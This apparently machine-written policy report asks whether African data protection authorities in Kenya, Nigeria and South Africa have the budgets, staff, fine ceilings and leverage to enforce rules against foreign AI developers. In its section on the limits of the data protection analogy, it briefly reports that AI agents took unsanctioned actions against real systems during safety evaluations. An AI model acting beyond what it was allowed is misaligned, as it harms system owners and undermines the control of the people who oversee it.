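# Can smaller states enforce AI rules against foreign developers? Evidence from African data protection authorities

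## What does it mean to say that enforcement capacity is the binding constraint?

Enforcement capacity is the money, staff, technical skill and working procedures that a public authority uses to make companies and officials obey a law. It has become an issue for artificial intelligence because a few companies, almost all in the United States or China, train the most capable AI models, but people use those models nearly everywhere. Governments that host none of these companies are still writing rules for them. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) compared twenty such jurisdictions, including Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa. It found many provisions, but only 22 per cent were in binding law.

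On one common view, a state's main difficulty comes after it passes a binding law, because its regulator lacks the people and money to apply the law to a large foreign company. Economists would say that, on this view, capacity is the binding constraint, meaning the shortage whose easing would improve the result most under current conditions. This is a stronger claim than that regulators are short of money, and it can be wrong even where they are. Africa is a good place to examine it because most African countries now have a data protection law and an authority to enforce it, and several of those authorities have acted against foreign technology companies.

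### Authorities, developers and deployers

A data protection authority is the public body that supervises and enforces a country's law on personal data. *An assessment of the enforcement mechanisms in African data protection laws* (Raji, Wilder and colleagues, 2025) examines the laws of twenty African countries, all of which required such a body. Authorities issue guidance, register the organisations that handle personal data, investigate violations and impose sanctions. Nigeria and South Africa set up new, independent authorities, while Eswatini, Rwanda and Zimbabwe each gave the job to an existing agency.

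A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can do many unrelated tasks. Legislators have tried to define the frontier by the computing power used in training. California's Senate Bill 53 counts a model as frontier if its training took more than 10^26 operations, and the European Union's AI Act presumes "systemic risk" above 10^25. By published estimates, even Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada fall below California's threshold. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its own service, such as a bank, a hospital or a ministry.

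AI rules can apply at two levels. Model-level duties fall on the developer and concern the model itself, such as testing before release whether it gives real help to someone who wants to make a biological weapon. Deployment-level duties concern how anyone offers or uses an AI system in the country. For example, a bank that uses the model to score loan applicants might have to let rejected applicants ask for a human decision. Frontier developers can also owe deployment-level duties, for instance if they sell a chatbot directly to the public in Nairobi.

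Whether a duty applies to an application or to the underlying model largely determines where the evidence is. The bank is in the country, with premises, records and a licence it could lose, and the rejected applicant knows about the rejection. The developer's test results are on its own computers abroad. Schwab and colleagues point out that a model acquires its capabilities in training and passes them on to every system that uses it, so an inspector cannot see them by looking at one application. For example, whether a model can generate sexual imagery of children depends on the developer's training data and safety tuning, but the images may appear wherever the model is available. Schwab and colleagues found no jurisdiction outside the European Union that puts a binding duty on model developers to evaluate their models.

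### The test for a binding constraint

The term comes from development economics. Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005), in *Growth Diagnostics*, objected to the long lists of reforms that advisers gave to poor countries, whose governments could carry out only a few of them. They began from an economy with many distortions at once, such as bad taxes, missing markets and unreliable courts, and asked how a change in one of them affects welfare:

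du/dτⱼ = −λⱼ + Σᵢ λᵢ · ∂(μᵢˢ − μᵢᵖ)/∂τⱼ

Here u is the welfare of the average member of society, τⱼ is the size of distortion j, and λⱼ is the direct gain from shrinking that distortion a little. The sum adds up the side effects. In it, μᵢˢ and μᵢᵖ are the values that society and private agents place on activity i, and shrinking one distortion can widen the gap between these values in other activities. Nobody can work out most of these side effects in advance, so the three economists advise a government to target the distortion with the largest λ, where the direct gain is most likely to outweigh the side effects.

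The most visible shortage need not be the one with the largest λ. Brazil and El Salvador both had low savings, few years of schooling and slow growth, but low savings held back growth only in Brazil. Brazilian borrowers paid high interest rates for scarce savings, and the real overnight rate passed 30 per cent in the late 1990s. Banks in El Salvador had more money than local firms wanted to borrow and were lending to companies in neighbouring countries. When Salvadorans abroad sent more money home, investment did not rise.

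Likewise, having only a dozen staff does not prove that capacity is a regulator's binding constraint. The test is whether easing that shortage alone would improve compliance by foreign companies more than easing another would, for example whether doubling the number of investigators would help more than rewriting the statute. No government runs that experiment cleanly, so the evidence has to come from differences between countries and changes over time, which are easy to misread. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (2026), a comparison of rules on misinformation, notes that apprehensions in South Korea rose in 2024 as the police set up a dedicated task force. The task force may have caused the rise, but public alarm could also have produced both.

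The binding constraint can also change. The Dominican Republic grew fast for more than a decade after modest reforms, until weak institutions, which had mattered less when the country was poorer, helped cause a banking crisis. Similarly, a regulator that gets the investigators it needs may then face another obstacle, such as a company that would rather leave the market than comply.

Mercer-Blackman argues in *Constraints to growth* that the method seldom yields priorities, because an analyst can show almost any problem to be a major constraint in some context. Okolo, Abiero and Musoni, in *Artificial intelligence and data governance in Africa* (2026), call for simultaneous work on data infrastructure, institutional capacity, regional coordination and accountability. Good governance may eventually need all four, but a finance ministry with one grant to spend has to choose among them, so it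 needs at least a rough ranking.

### The enforcement chain

Getting a company to comply takes six steps. Tech Hive Advisory's *Bimonthly Update on Privacy in Africa (January & February 2026)* (2026) reports several cases from Kenya and South Africa that illustrate them.

1. **Detect.** Somebody has to notice the breach. When a Kenyan school disclosed a child's examination results in a national newspaper without the parents' consent, any reader of the paper could see it.
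2. **Establish jurisdiction.** The law has to cover this company and this conduct. Eleven of the twenty laws that Raji and colleagues read apply to organisations outside the country.
3. **Investigate.** The authority has to obtain documents and answers. When Kenya's regulator first wrote to organisations, some asked "Who are you?", as its outgoing head, Immaculate Kassait, recalls in allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). South Africa's regulator now gives selected organisations fourteen days to file a compliance report and warns that inspectors may visit afterwards. A company with no office there has less to fear from a visit.
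4. **Decide.** An official with the legal power to do so has to find a breach and set a remedy. Lesotho passed its law in 2011 and, according to Cenfri's *Reassessing the role of data protection authorities in Africa* (2026), has still not appointed the commission that would take such decisions.
5. **Survive appeal.** The company may go to court. A Kenyan court recently held that the authority can determine complaints and issue fines but cannot rule on violations of the constitution, so a decision that strays into that territory is exposed.
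6. **Collect or compel.** The money has to arrive, or the conduct has to stop. Kenya's authority suspended Worldcoin, a digital identity project that scans people's irises, in 2023. It confirmed the deletion of the data in early 2026, after a court ruling.

The chances of passing each step multiply. If an authority has an 80 per cent chance of passing each of the six steps once it has passed the one before, its chance of securing compliance is 0.8 to the sixth power, or about 26 per cent. If the chance for investigation alone drops to 5 per cent, the overall chance falls to 1.6 per cent. Making the other five steps certain would raise it only to 5 per cent, while restoring investigation to 80 per cent would raise it to 26 per cent. If pₖ is the probability of passing step k and P is the product of all six, a small improvement in pₖ raises P at the rate P/pₖ, which is largest where pₖ is smallest.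 In practice, a company may comply early to avoid the later steps, but only if it believes they would work.

### The rival explanations

Money and staff help at every step, which may be why people so often cite capacity first. In September 2026, Abdoulaye Tall, chair of the law committee of Senegal's National Assembly, called for more resources for Africa's data protection authorities (allAfrica's *Afrique*, 2026). Cenfri describes many of them as overburdened and underfunded. Four other shortages could also weaken enforcement.

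The most obvious constraint other than capacity is legal authority. Officials cannot enforce non-binding frameworks such as strategy documents, and the *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) found that when a framework in the Global South covered one of the policy areas it reviewed, the framework was non-binding 78 per cent of the time. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* found that the African and Asia-Pacific groups had the highest average scores for formal powers over misinformation, while the most detailed enforcement cases came from Singapore and the European Commission. This is only weak evidence that capacity matters more than law, because Singapore and the Commission also publish more about what they do, and researchers have little evidence of enforcement by regulators that don't publish it.

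A state's leverage over a company is what the company stands to lose there if it refuses to comply. A state with a small market has little leverage, and it may have less over AI than it did over data protection. Schwab and colleagues relay an argument that European privacy law spread because firms rebuilt their data systems for Europe and had no reason to keep a weaker version for everyone else. An AI company can sell the same model everywhere and supply full documentation only where a regulator insists. If that is right, each state gets roughly as much compliance as its own market gives it the leverage to demand.

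Political will can fail even when the law is good and the staff are in post. On 8 June 2026 Niger's government abolished nine public bodies, and Benin Web TV's *Niger* (2026) lists the data protection authority among them. Its functions went to the ministries of justice and the interior, according to Tech Hive Advisory's *Bimonthly Update on Privacy in Africa (May & June)*. A data protection authority would normally supervise those ministries. The stated aim was to rationalise spending, so the case is partly about money as well.

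The last candidate is access to information. Developers hold most of what is known about their models' capabilities, so an authority could have a clear statute, a determined government and ten good engineers and still have nothing to examine. Access overlaps with capacity, since skilled staff ask better questions, but the test separates them. If ten more engineers would change nothing until the developer opened its records, access is the binding constraint.

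### Why data protection is the best available test

AI law is too new to have an enforcement record outside a few places, but data protection law has one. Cape Verde passed Africa's first data protection law in 2001, and Burkina Faso set up the first data protection authority in 2007. Many of the continent's laws claim jurisdiction over foreign organisations, which a state also needs to enforce AI rules against a foreign frontier developer.

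The same officials are also taking on AI work. TechCabal's *Why African countries are using data protection laws as backdoor* (2026) reports that Angola, Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and several other states are revising their data protection laws to cover automated decisions and data scraping. Angola's proposal would restrict scraping and require entities involved in AI systems to adopt data practices that prevent discrimination, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Africa's Data Protection Reforms*. Some authorities have already acted under existing powers. Morocco imposed a moratorium on facial recognition in 2019, and Senegal's commission refused a company's request to monitor employees with it in 2023, according to Dorcas Tsebee and Ridwan Oloyede, writing for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Of the 39 African laws they counted, 35 gave people a right not to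 be subject to purely automated decisions, which in effect places a duty on those who deploy AI.

Mozambique, Rwanda and Tanzania are exceptions to the handover because they are creating separate AI authorities. These bodies will start with no record, so the history of their data protection counterparts is the closest guide to what may happen to them.

### Where the analogy breaks down

People affected by a personal data breach often notice it. A borrower whose lender messages all her contacts knows that something has happened, and her complaint completes the first step in the chain. A dangerous capability in a model usually has no such witness. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute and two frontier developers published accounts of AI agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems during tests. Schwab and colleagues note that the institute alone recorded nineteen such events in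 ten evaluation runs. The people running the tests found these events, which no member of the public in Lusaka or Dakar could have reported.

The contrast is one of degree, since plenty of data misuse is also invisible. Tsebee and Oloyede warn that opaque algorithms leave people unaware of how decisions about them were made. The laws also differ in scope. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) calls African data protection laws "insufficient to regulate AI" because they protect only the privacy of personal data.

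Because of these differences, the data protection record is better evidence of what authorities cannot enforce against AI developers than of what they can. An authority that cannot hold a foreign company accountable for a breach that thousands of people have seen is unlikely to enforce rules about a capability that only the developer has measured. Success against visible breaches is much weaker evidence that an authority could enforce rules about hidden capabilities, but it is good evidence that it could enforce deployment-level duties, where the people affected can again complain.

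### How many laws and authorities there are

Trackers differ slightly on how many African countries have data protection laws and operational authorities. *Data Governance Across Africa* (2026), from CIPIT, a centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, counted 44 countries with laws and 37 with operational authorities in April 2026. It also counted seven countries without a law out of a total of 54, which leaves three unaccounted for. The payments company Yellow Card counted 45 laws and 39 authorities that same month, according to TechTrendsKE's *45 African Countries Have Enacted Data Protection Legislation, Yellow Card Report* (2026). A 2025 roundup cited in AlgeriaTech's *The Numbers That Changed the Narrative* counted 44 laws and at least 38 authorities.

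Timing explains some of the spread. Burundi's National Assembly adopted a law on 15 January 2026, which took Tech Hive Advisory's total to about 45, and the Republic of Congo inaugurated its authority at about the same time. Definitions probably explain more, because counting laws gives a different total from counting working offices. Comoros has had a law since 2021, but Tech Hive Advisory's *Bimonthly Update on Privacy in Africa (May - June 2025)* (2025) called its enforcement theoretical because the country had not yet set up its authority. Niger abolished its authority after the April counts, so any of those counts that included it is now one too high.

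## How much money, staff and work do African data protection authorities have?

Budgets, staff numbers and caseloads are a better guide to an authority's capacity than a count of operational authorities, in which an office with five employees counts the same as one with a hundred. Kenya and South Africa publish enough detail to compare their authorities.

Kenya's Office of the Data Protection Commissioner opened in November 2020. Its accounts for the year to June 2025 appear in the Office of the Auditor-General's *Report of the Auditor-General on Office of the Data Protection Commissioner*. The auditors accepted the accounts, including the Kenyan spending figures below, as fair. Their opinion did not cover the pages on performance, so the caseload figures are unaudited.

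South Africa's Information Regulator enforces the country's access to information law as well as its data protection law. The regulator started in December 2016, when its first five members had only copies of the data protection law and the use of a boardroom, as its chair, Pansy Tlakula, recalls in its *2025/2026 Annual Performance Plan* (2025). It has since grown to 112 staff.

| | Kenya, year to June 2025 | South Africa, year to March 2025 |
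|---|---|---|
| Budget | KSh 860.3 million | R110.9 million |
| Budget in US dollars | about 6.7 million | about 6.1 million |
| Budget per inhabitant | about 12 US cents | about 10 US cents |
| Staff | about 100 | 112 |
| Pay as a share of the budget | 24% | 74% |
| Complaints | 2,071 | more than 3,800 (following year) |
| Complaints per member of staff | about 21 | about 34 |
| Breach notices | 81 | 2,374 |

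The South African budget comes from the Information Regulator's *2026/2027 Annual Performance Plan*. The complaint figures come from *Information Regulator sounds alarm over data breaches* (2026), the compliance firm Moonstone's account of a briefing. The dollar values assume 129 Kenyan shillings and 18.2 rand to the dollar, roughly the average rates at the time, and populations of 55 million in Kenya and 63 million in South Africa.

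Kenya's headcount of roughly 100 is an estimate, based on the auditors' note that two employees with disabilities made up about 2 per cent of the workforce. Any headcount from 80 to 133 would round to the same share. The South African complaints figure is from a later year than the staff figure, and any hiring in between would lower the number of complaints per employee.

The number of South African breach notices is also uncertain. The regulator's 2025 plan gave a total of 1,727 for the year, but Tlakula later gave 2,374 at a briefing covered by ITWeb (2025), a technology news site, and The Citizen's *SA data breaches surge 40% as regulator warns of cybersecurity shortfalls* (2025). An earlier ITWeb article gave a total of just over 1,700 for the previous financial year, so the plan may have repeated an old number.

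South Africa's 10 cents a head covers work under two laws, one on data protection and one on access to information. In the 2026/27 budget, the data protection division gets R22.4 million and the access to information division gets R16.3 million, a split of 58 to 42. If shared costs were split the same way in 2024/25, data protection cost about R64 million, or 6 cents a head.

South Africa has the continent's largest economy and Kenya one of the larger ones south of the Sahara, so authorities in many other countries probably have less money. Lesotho has no authority to fund because its government has still not appointed a commission. The table therefore probably overstates what a small state could spend on a case against a large company.

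### What the money buys

The South African and Kenyan authorities have nearly equal budgets, but an employee costs about $40,000 a year on average in South Africa and about $16,000 in Kenya. Kenya's office can therefore pay a similar number of people and still have three-quarters of its budget left for other spending.

The office's largest expense after pay was advertising and publicity, at KSh 149.3 million. It spent 50.9 million on rent, 47.2 million on compliance and inspection, 44.8 million on hospitality, and 42.1 million on investigations and enforcement. The last figure, about $325,000, excludes investigators' salaries and so understates the full cost of investigating. Even so, it is a small budget for any case that needs foreign travel, forensic software and outside experts.

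Priorities explain part of this shortage. During the year, a supplementary budget gave the office another KSh 42 million for awareness campaigns, almost exactly as much as it spent on investigations. If the money had not been earmarked, it could have doubled the investigations budget. The office has a reason to choose awareness campaigns, because people who have never heard of the law will not complain under it. Even with the extra money, its campaign reached only 22 of the country's 47 counties.

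South Africa's regulator has much less money it can reallocate. Its data protection division gets R22.4 million in 2026/27, of which R21.4 million goes to pay, leaving R946,000 (a little over $50,000) for everything else. Lawyers and computer specialists are in a separate administration programme with a budget of R82.9 million, so the division has more support than its own budget pays for. But the legal team has to use that same budget to defend decisions under both laws.

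The Information Regulator expects a tight budget to leave it unable to bring or defend court proceedings effectively, and it proposes settling some matters. Tlakula would like more cases to reach open court, because South African judges have decided few questions under the data protection law, but she worries about the cost. A company with a large legal department may not need a strong case on appeal if the regulator cannot afford to argue for long.

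### Who pays, and with what strings

African authorities draw on several kinds of income, and each gives somebody a different hold over them.

Kenya's data protection office received KSh 810.3 million, or 94 per cent of its budget, from the government through a vote of parliament. This kind of funding makes an authority independent of the companies it regulates but dependent on the state, which is also one of the largest users of personal data. The government's transfer fell by about 5 per cent from KSh 857 million the year before. The fall was not necessarily a punishment, but it shows that the government could punish the office by cutting its budget.

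The Treasury sends the office's money through the State Department for ICT and the Digital Economy, part of a ministry with an interest in the growth of the industry the office polices. The money also arrives late. Kenya's financial year starts on 1 July, but the first instalment for 2024/25 reached the office on 14 August and the twelfth on 30 June, the last day of the year. The supplementary money came in three parts from 7 May onwards, which left less than eight weeks to spend it.

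Immaculate Kassait, then the commissioner, reported that late releases of funds held up the office's work. The office still spent nearly all of its budget, so the delays probably affected when it did its work more than how much it did. Such delays are a bigger problem for a long investigation than for a publicity campaign, because an official who cannot count on next month's money will hesitate to hire an expert for a year.

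Until recently, South Africa's regulator operated as a branch of the Department of Justice. In March 2024 it became a listed national public entity, a status meant to give it its own administration. Two years later it still relied on the department for some of its computer systems and blamed the slow separation for delays in buying services. It has also fined the department R5 million, and Moonstone reports that the dispute is still in court.

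Kenya's data protection authority collected KSh 57.2 million in registration fees from organisations that handle personal data. It could spend only the KSh 50 million in its approved budget and carried the rest forward, so even the money it raised itself did not give it much freedom over its spending.

Fees also reward an authority for registering thousands of local businesses. The office issued 6,965 registration certificates, against a target of 10,000, which works out at roughly KSh 8,000, or just over $60, for each. At that rate, registering every frontier developer in the world would not pay for one investigator. A much larger fee for very large companies would raise more money, but the authority would then depend on a few companies that could threaten to leave.

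Kenya's data protection office received KSh 0.75 million in fines and penalties, less than 0.1 per cent of its budget. Fines are therefore too small a source of income to give it much motive to pursue whoever pays most readily.

Sponsors gave Kenya's data protection office KSh 6.1 million to host its annual data privacy day. The accounts describe them only as various donors, so outsiders cannot tell whether any are companies the office supervises, though the sum may be too small for this to matter. The office has also drawn up terms for a new data management system under a World Bank project. South Africa's regulator has not settled on a funding model and is considering donor money, charges for its services and income from access to information procedures.

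Eswatini, Rwanda and Zimbabwe have each given the job of data protection to an existing agency, where it can share offices, lawyers and income. This may be the cheapest way for a very small state to start, but data protection then competes with the agency's older duties, and the agency may be reluctant to pursue companies on which its other work depends.

### Staff who learn the job and leave

Tlakula calls the South African regulator a "training ground" for the country's data privacy experts. The work needs people who understand both law and technology, and once the regulator has trained them, private companies offer them more. She reports high turnover in the two divisions that enforce the laws and in the technology division, whose staff would also handle any supervision of AI. In 2024/25 the regulator paid R486,000 for unused leave to people who had resigned. Kassait's office in Nairobi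 also named losing trained staff as a risk, because of demand from industry.

The South African regulator lists inadequate human resources, low morale and a shortage of technology staff among its weaknesses, but it also lists filled critical vacancies and qualified, experienced staff among its strengths. Both can be true if the regulator can recruit people but not keep them. If so, raising salaries would help more than adding posts, because new recruits would also leave. Someone who could test a frontier model would be even harder to keep, since AI companies want the same skills.

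South Africa's regulator has since received more money, but it now aims to complete a smaller share of complaints on time than it did before the increase. Its budget rose by 22 per cent in 2025/26, to R135.7 million, and its allocation for pay rose by 29 per cent. In 2024/25 it completed 66 per cent of complex data protection complaints within twelve months, and its target for 2026/27 is 50 per cent. For simple complaints, it completed 90 per cent within three months, and the target is 70 per cent.

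This is weak evidence against spending more. Breach notices rose by more than 40 per cent, from 198 a month in 2024/25 to 284 a month in the first part of 2025/26, according to ITWeb, so at least one part of the work grew faster than the money. New staff also take time to become useful. Managers may also have chosen targets they were sure to meet, because the regulator measures its own performance by the share of targets it achieves. Still, the episode suggests that a funding increase of a fifth will not show up quickly in results.

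The Information Regulator lists among its weaknesses a delay in finishing the rules of procedure for its Enforcement Committee, which hears the serious data protection cases. It plans to publish them in 2026/27. Working procedures are part of enforcement capacity. Finishing these would cost very little, but a bigger budget alone would not be enough to get them finished.

### What fills the working day

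Kenya's office closed 1,988 of its 2,071 complaints within the year, about eight every working day. Only 101 ended in a formal determination, roughly two a week. The office gives no breakdown of how the rest ended. Some complainants may have settled, withdrawn or complained about something the law doesn't cover. Someone would have to read a sample of the files to know whether "resolved" meant that a company changed its conduct.

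It also does not publish a breakdown by subject. Many of its best-known cases involve digital lenders that message borrowers' contacts. These cases are practical for a small authority because the evidence is on people's phones.

Besides handling complaints, the same hundred or so people reviewed 76 assessments of risky data projects, answered 143 requests for advice, wrote eight guidance notes and carried out 46 audits, four short of their target. The office reports that they also dealt with 89 litigation matters, but another page of the same report states that the office was involved in no court cases that year. Inconsistencies like this are a reason to treat the unaudited figures as approximate.

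Breach notices dominate the South African regulator's workload. Organisations must by law report security compromises, and the regulator must assess each report. By August 2026 it had received more than 8,000, including over 1,220 since April, or roughly 250 a month since then. That monthly rate is lower than in 2025 but well above that of 2024/25. One official told ITWeb that the regulator had too few staff to handle complaints effectively and was borrowing people from its technology unit.

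Kenya's 81 breach notices look very low beside South Africa's 2,374. Kenya has nearly as many people, and better security is unlikely to explain a difference of almost thirty to one. South African companies may be more used to reporting, though the regulator there believes that some organisations still do not report breaches. If Kenyan companies reported at the South African rate, Kenya's regulator would receive about 2,000 more notices a year, which would roughly double its combined load of complaints and notices.

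The rest of the South African caseload is mostly domestic. About a tenth of the 3,800 complaints concerned direct marketing, such as unwanted sales calls. Others concerned gated housing estates, where guards collect visitors' personal details at the entrance. This practice caused so much anger that the regulator made a code of conduct on it a priority. ITWeb counted 1,092 complaints about marketing, gated estates and similar matters during part of 2024/25.

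Other public bodies also send the regulator work. A judicial inquiry into corruption in the criminal justice system referred one matter in February 2026 and several more in August. The access to information law adds more work, including the annual reports that 853 public bodies must submit to the regulator. Only 417 submitted theirs on time in 2026, so staff must also chase the rest.

### Investigations the authority starts itself

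When the public cannot see a harm, the authority has to decide to look for it. Kenya's office aimed to start and finish twelve investigations in 2024/25 and slightly exceeded that target, explaining that some cases put large volumes of personal data at risk. That is about one such investigation a month, compared with more than 170 complaints.

A rough calculation shows why the number is so low. Suppose half of the office's hundred employees handled complaints, surely an overestimate. Each would have closed about 40 in the year, so moving five of them to a year-long investigation of one AI developer would leave 200 complaints unresolved. If only 25 people handle complaints, it would leave 400 unresolved, a fifth of the annual total. Complainants would notice the delay at once, but nobody outside the office would notice if it never began the investigation.

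Similarly, the South African regulator's 2026/27 plan sets three targets for its data protection division, and all of them concern complaints. The access to information division, by contrast, has a target of 50 assessments on its own initiative, down from 80 the year before. The data protection staff do start cases themselves, often after a breach notice. When ransomware crippled the South African Bureau of Standards in 2024, the regulator examined the bureau's general compliance as well as the attack, found several violations and gave it 90 days to improve. The regulator now also demands compliance reports from selected organisations on its own initiative.

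Most of these investigations concern domestic organisations. Moonstone names six organisations as under investigation or assessment in August 2026. Five are South African (two banks, two government bodies and a supermarket chain), and the sixth is Truecaller, a Swedish company whose app identifies callers.

Wealthier regulators face the same pressure from far more complaints. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office received 42,315 data protection complaints in 2024/25, up from 39,721, according to SCL's *ICO Annual Report 2024-25*. It still opened investigations into how TikTok, Reddit and the image-sharing site Imgur use children's data. The British office received about 610 complaints per million inhabitants, compared with about 60 for the South African regulator and about 38 for the Kenyan office.

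Britons are probably more likely than Kenyans to know that they can complain, and to expect a result. They are unlikely to suffer sixteen times as many violations. In the South African regulator's own surveys, 59 per cent of people knew of their right to privacy in 2022/23 and 33 per cent a year later, a drop so steep that the method may have changed.

This complicates the case for Kenya's publicity budget. If the campaigns led Kenyans to complain at the British rate, the office would receive nearly 34,000 complaints a year, or more than 300 for each member of staff, and would be unable to investigate them all. An authority with a fixed budget has to choose between hearing about more violations and investigating the ones it already knows about.

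Both authorities have raised concerns about foreign technology companies. Kenya's office lists the reluctance of "data superpowers (e.g., Facebook)" to follow data protection rules among the issues that shape its strategy. In her foreword to the 2026/27 plan, Tlakula condemns Grok, the AI model on the social network X, for producing degrading images of real people. But an investigator's work on Grok would not count toward any of her data protection division's three targets unless somebody had complained.

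## How large are the fines, and are they paid?

When an authority does find a breach, its statute caps the fine it can impose. The cap differs greatly between Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa, and the gap is widest for the largest companies.

### Three fine ceilings

Kenya's *Data Protection Act* limits a penalty notice to KSh 5 million (about $39,000) or, for a business, 1 per cent of its turnover in the previous financial year, "whichever is lower". Every business with a turnover above KSh 500 million ($3.9 million) therefore has the same ceiling of KSh 5 million, whether it is a mid-sized supermarket chain or a frontier developer. The Act does not specify whether turnover outside Kenya counts, but counting it could not raise the ceiling above KSh 5 million.

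The *Nigeria Data Protection Act* (2023) caps fines at a fixed sum or 2 per cent of annual gross revenue, whichever is greater. The fixed sum is ₦10 million (about $7,000 at 1,400 naira to the dollar) for organisations "of major importance", which operate in Nigeria and handle the data of more people than a threshold set by the regulator, the Nigeria Data Protection Commission. For all other organisations it is ₦2 million. *Enforcing data privacy in Kenya and Nigeria* (Juma and Faturoti, 2025) describes this second group as facing a reduced fine of ₦2 million, but the 2 per cent rule applies to them too. The category therefore affects the ceiling only for organisations with annual revenue below ₦500 million (roughly $360,000).

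Whose revenue counts matters much more in Nigeria than in Kenya. The Nigerian Act refers to "its annual gross revenue", meaning that of the controller or processor that broke the law. A controller is whoever decides why and how to process the data. If a foreign parent company makes those decisions, its revenue should count, though it could argue that its Nigerian subsidiary is the controller. The Act also doesn't specify whether revenue from outside Nigeria counts, whereas the European Union's data protection regulation refers to "total worldwide annual turnover". A Nigerian court would have to settle the point, and courts often interpret unclear penalties in favour of the party facing them.

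South Africa's *Protection of Personal Information Act* (2013) caps fines at R10 million, about $550,000, whatever the size of the company. In its best-known cases, the Information Regulator first ordered an organisation to fix the breach and fined it only for ignoring the order. An organisation that breaks the law may therefore pay nothing if it complies once ordered. According to Mzekandaba's *POPIA grace period limits regulator's fines* (2026), the regulator's chair, Tlakula, regards the grace period for public bodies as a key weakness. BusinessTech's *Two departments nailed with R5 million fines in South Africa* (2026) reports that the regulator is considering a proposal for immediate fines.

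### When a fine deters

A company that cares only about money will obey the law if it expects to lose more by breaking it than it gains:

p × c × F > G

Here p is the chance that the authority sanctions the company, c is the chance that it then collects the money, F is the fine and G is the company's gain from the breach, including any costs it avoids. p covers every step of the enforcement chain up to the decision, and c covers the appeal and the collection.

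Neither p nor c can exceed 100 per cent, so a fine smaller than the gain from a breach cannot deter it, even if the authority catches every breach. More money and staff can raise p and c, but only legislators can raise the legal limit on F.

Suppose a frontier developer earns $50 billion a year worldwide, including $10 million in each of the three countries. Suppose also that it saves $1 million by ignoring its data protection duties in one of them, roughly the annual cost of a small team to answer deletion requests and assess risks. If the company expects a 10 per cent chance of being fined, and a 50 per cent chance that the authority could then collect the fine, its chance of paying is 5 per cent.

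| Rule | Largest fine | Expected loss at a 5% chance of paying | Chance of paying needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | $39,000 | $1,900 | Even 100% is too low |
| South Africa | $550,000 | $27,000 | Even 100% is too low |
| Nigeria, counting Nigerian revenue | $200,000 | $10,000 | Even 100% is too low |
| Nigeria, counting worldwide revenue | $1 billion | $50 million | 0.1% |

The developer earns the equivalent of Kenya's maximum fine in about 24 seconds. Kenya's office would have to issue 26 maximum fines to match the $1 million gain. By January 2026, it had issued only 20 penalty notices in total, of any size, since the law took effect.

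If the 2 per cent rule applies to worldwide revenue, each additional $1 billion of revenue raises Nigeria's maximum fine by $20 million. If it applies only to Nigerian revenue, a developer with a small business there faces a lower maximum than in South Africa. In that case, with a 5 per cent chance of paying, the expected fine is at most a thousandth of the company's Nigerian revenue, so it deters only breaches that bring in less than that.

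The $1 billion figure also overstates what Nigeria could expect to collect. The commission must consider how many people a breach affected, how serious it was, whether the company intended it and how far the company cooperated. A breach that affected a few thousand Nigerians would hardly justify the maximum. If the commission imposed a fine of $10 million, a hundredth of the maximum, a company with a 5 per cent chance of paying would expect to lose $500,000, half of what it saved. The company would also have a reason to spend heavily on a court case, because the maximum fine differs by almost $1 billion between the two readings of "gross revenue".

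The gain could also be much larger than $1 million. The same developer earns about $4.2 billion a month. If it skipped a required test, released a model a month early and raised that month's revenue by 1 per cent, it would gain $42 million. Nigeria's maximum fine, even if calculated on worldwide revenue, would only just deter this if the developer had a 5 per cent chance of paying it.

### Penalties other than fines

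The formula leaves out much of what a company could lose. An authority may order it to stop processing data, which could cost far more than a fine in a valuable market. Customers may leave, or regulators in richer countries may open their own cases. Many companies also comply out of habit or because their lawyers tell them to. But most of these losses depend on the country's leverage, so they do little to deter a company that earns almost nothing there.

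Compensation is the most promising addition to fines in Kenya because it can grow with the number of victims. The Act entitles anyone who suffers damage, including distress, to compensation, and sets no upper limit. In November 2025, according to allAfrica, Kenya's office ordered Liquid Telecommunications Kenya to pay KSh 700,000 to a man whose data it had recorded without his consent and failed to erase. Eight awards of that size would exceed the maximum fine. If 10,000 people each received that amount, the company would owe KSh 7 billion, or about $54 million. But most victims never complain, and a company with a small office of its own can expect to settle with the few who do.

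In Nigeria, the commission can also make a company account for the profits it made from a breach. In theory, this removes the gain without the commission having to work out the right fine. But it would have to find out how much of the company's profit came from the breach, and the company holds the records.

Kenya and Nigeria also have criminal penalties. In Kenya, a person who ignores an enforcement notice, which is an order to fix a breach, risks up to two years in prison. In Nigeria, when a company commits an offence, its principal officers are also guilty unless they can prove that they did not consent and that they took proper care. Uganda has obtained a first conviction under its data protection law, while the Kenyan office's guidelines for prosecution were still only half finished in June 2025. The threat of prison is much weaker for an executive in California than for a director who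 lives in Nairobi or Lagos.

### What the authorities have imposed

Fines on domestic organisations have mostly been small. Juma and Faturoti put Kenya's total fines in 2023 at about $124,700, though its data protection office had issued more determinations than any other in Africa. South Africa issued a single fine of about $279,000. Angola fined the mobile operator Africell $150,000 for processing data without prior authorisation, and Nigeria fined banks and other institutions more than ₦350 million, roughly half a million dollars at that year's average exchange rate.

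Kenya's first well-known fines came in September 2023, when the office penalised a school, a mobile loan app and a Nairobi nightclub. The nightclub's fine was KSh 1.85 million, according to *Kenya’s Data Commissioner Sends Clear Message with Heavy Penalties* (Kombo, 2023). The office also fined the digital lender Mulla Pride KSh 2,975,000 for flooding people with calls and texts demanding repayment of other people's loans. It combined six complaints into one case and imposed about 60 per cent of the maximum for a single notice. The total could have been higher if the office had issued a separate notice for each complainant and the courts had accepted this.

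Juma and Faturoti argue that companies may come to treat such fines as an operating cost, and suggest adding a daily fine for breaches that continue. They consider whether Kenya kept its ceiling low to protect small businesses. Even if that was the aim, the flat limit of KSh 5 million mainly helps large companies, because it lowers the ceiling only for businesses with a turnover above KSh 500 million. A business with a turnover of KSh 100 million would have a ceiling of KSh 1 million with or without the flat limit, because fines are also limited to 1 per cent of turnover.

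In July 2025 Nigeria's commission fined the pay-television company MultiChoice ₦766 million, about half a million dollars. That is 77 times the Act's flat amount, so the commission presumably relied on the rule allowing fines of up to 2 per cent of revenue, which for a fine this large would require revenue of at least ₦38 billion. The fine was also more than twice the amount that Juma and Faturoti report for all of 2023.

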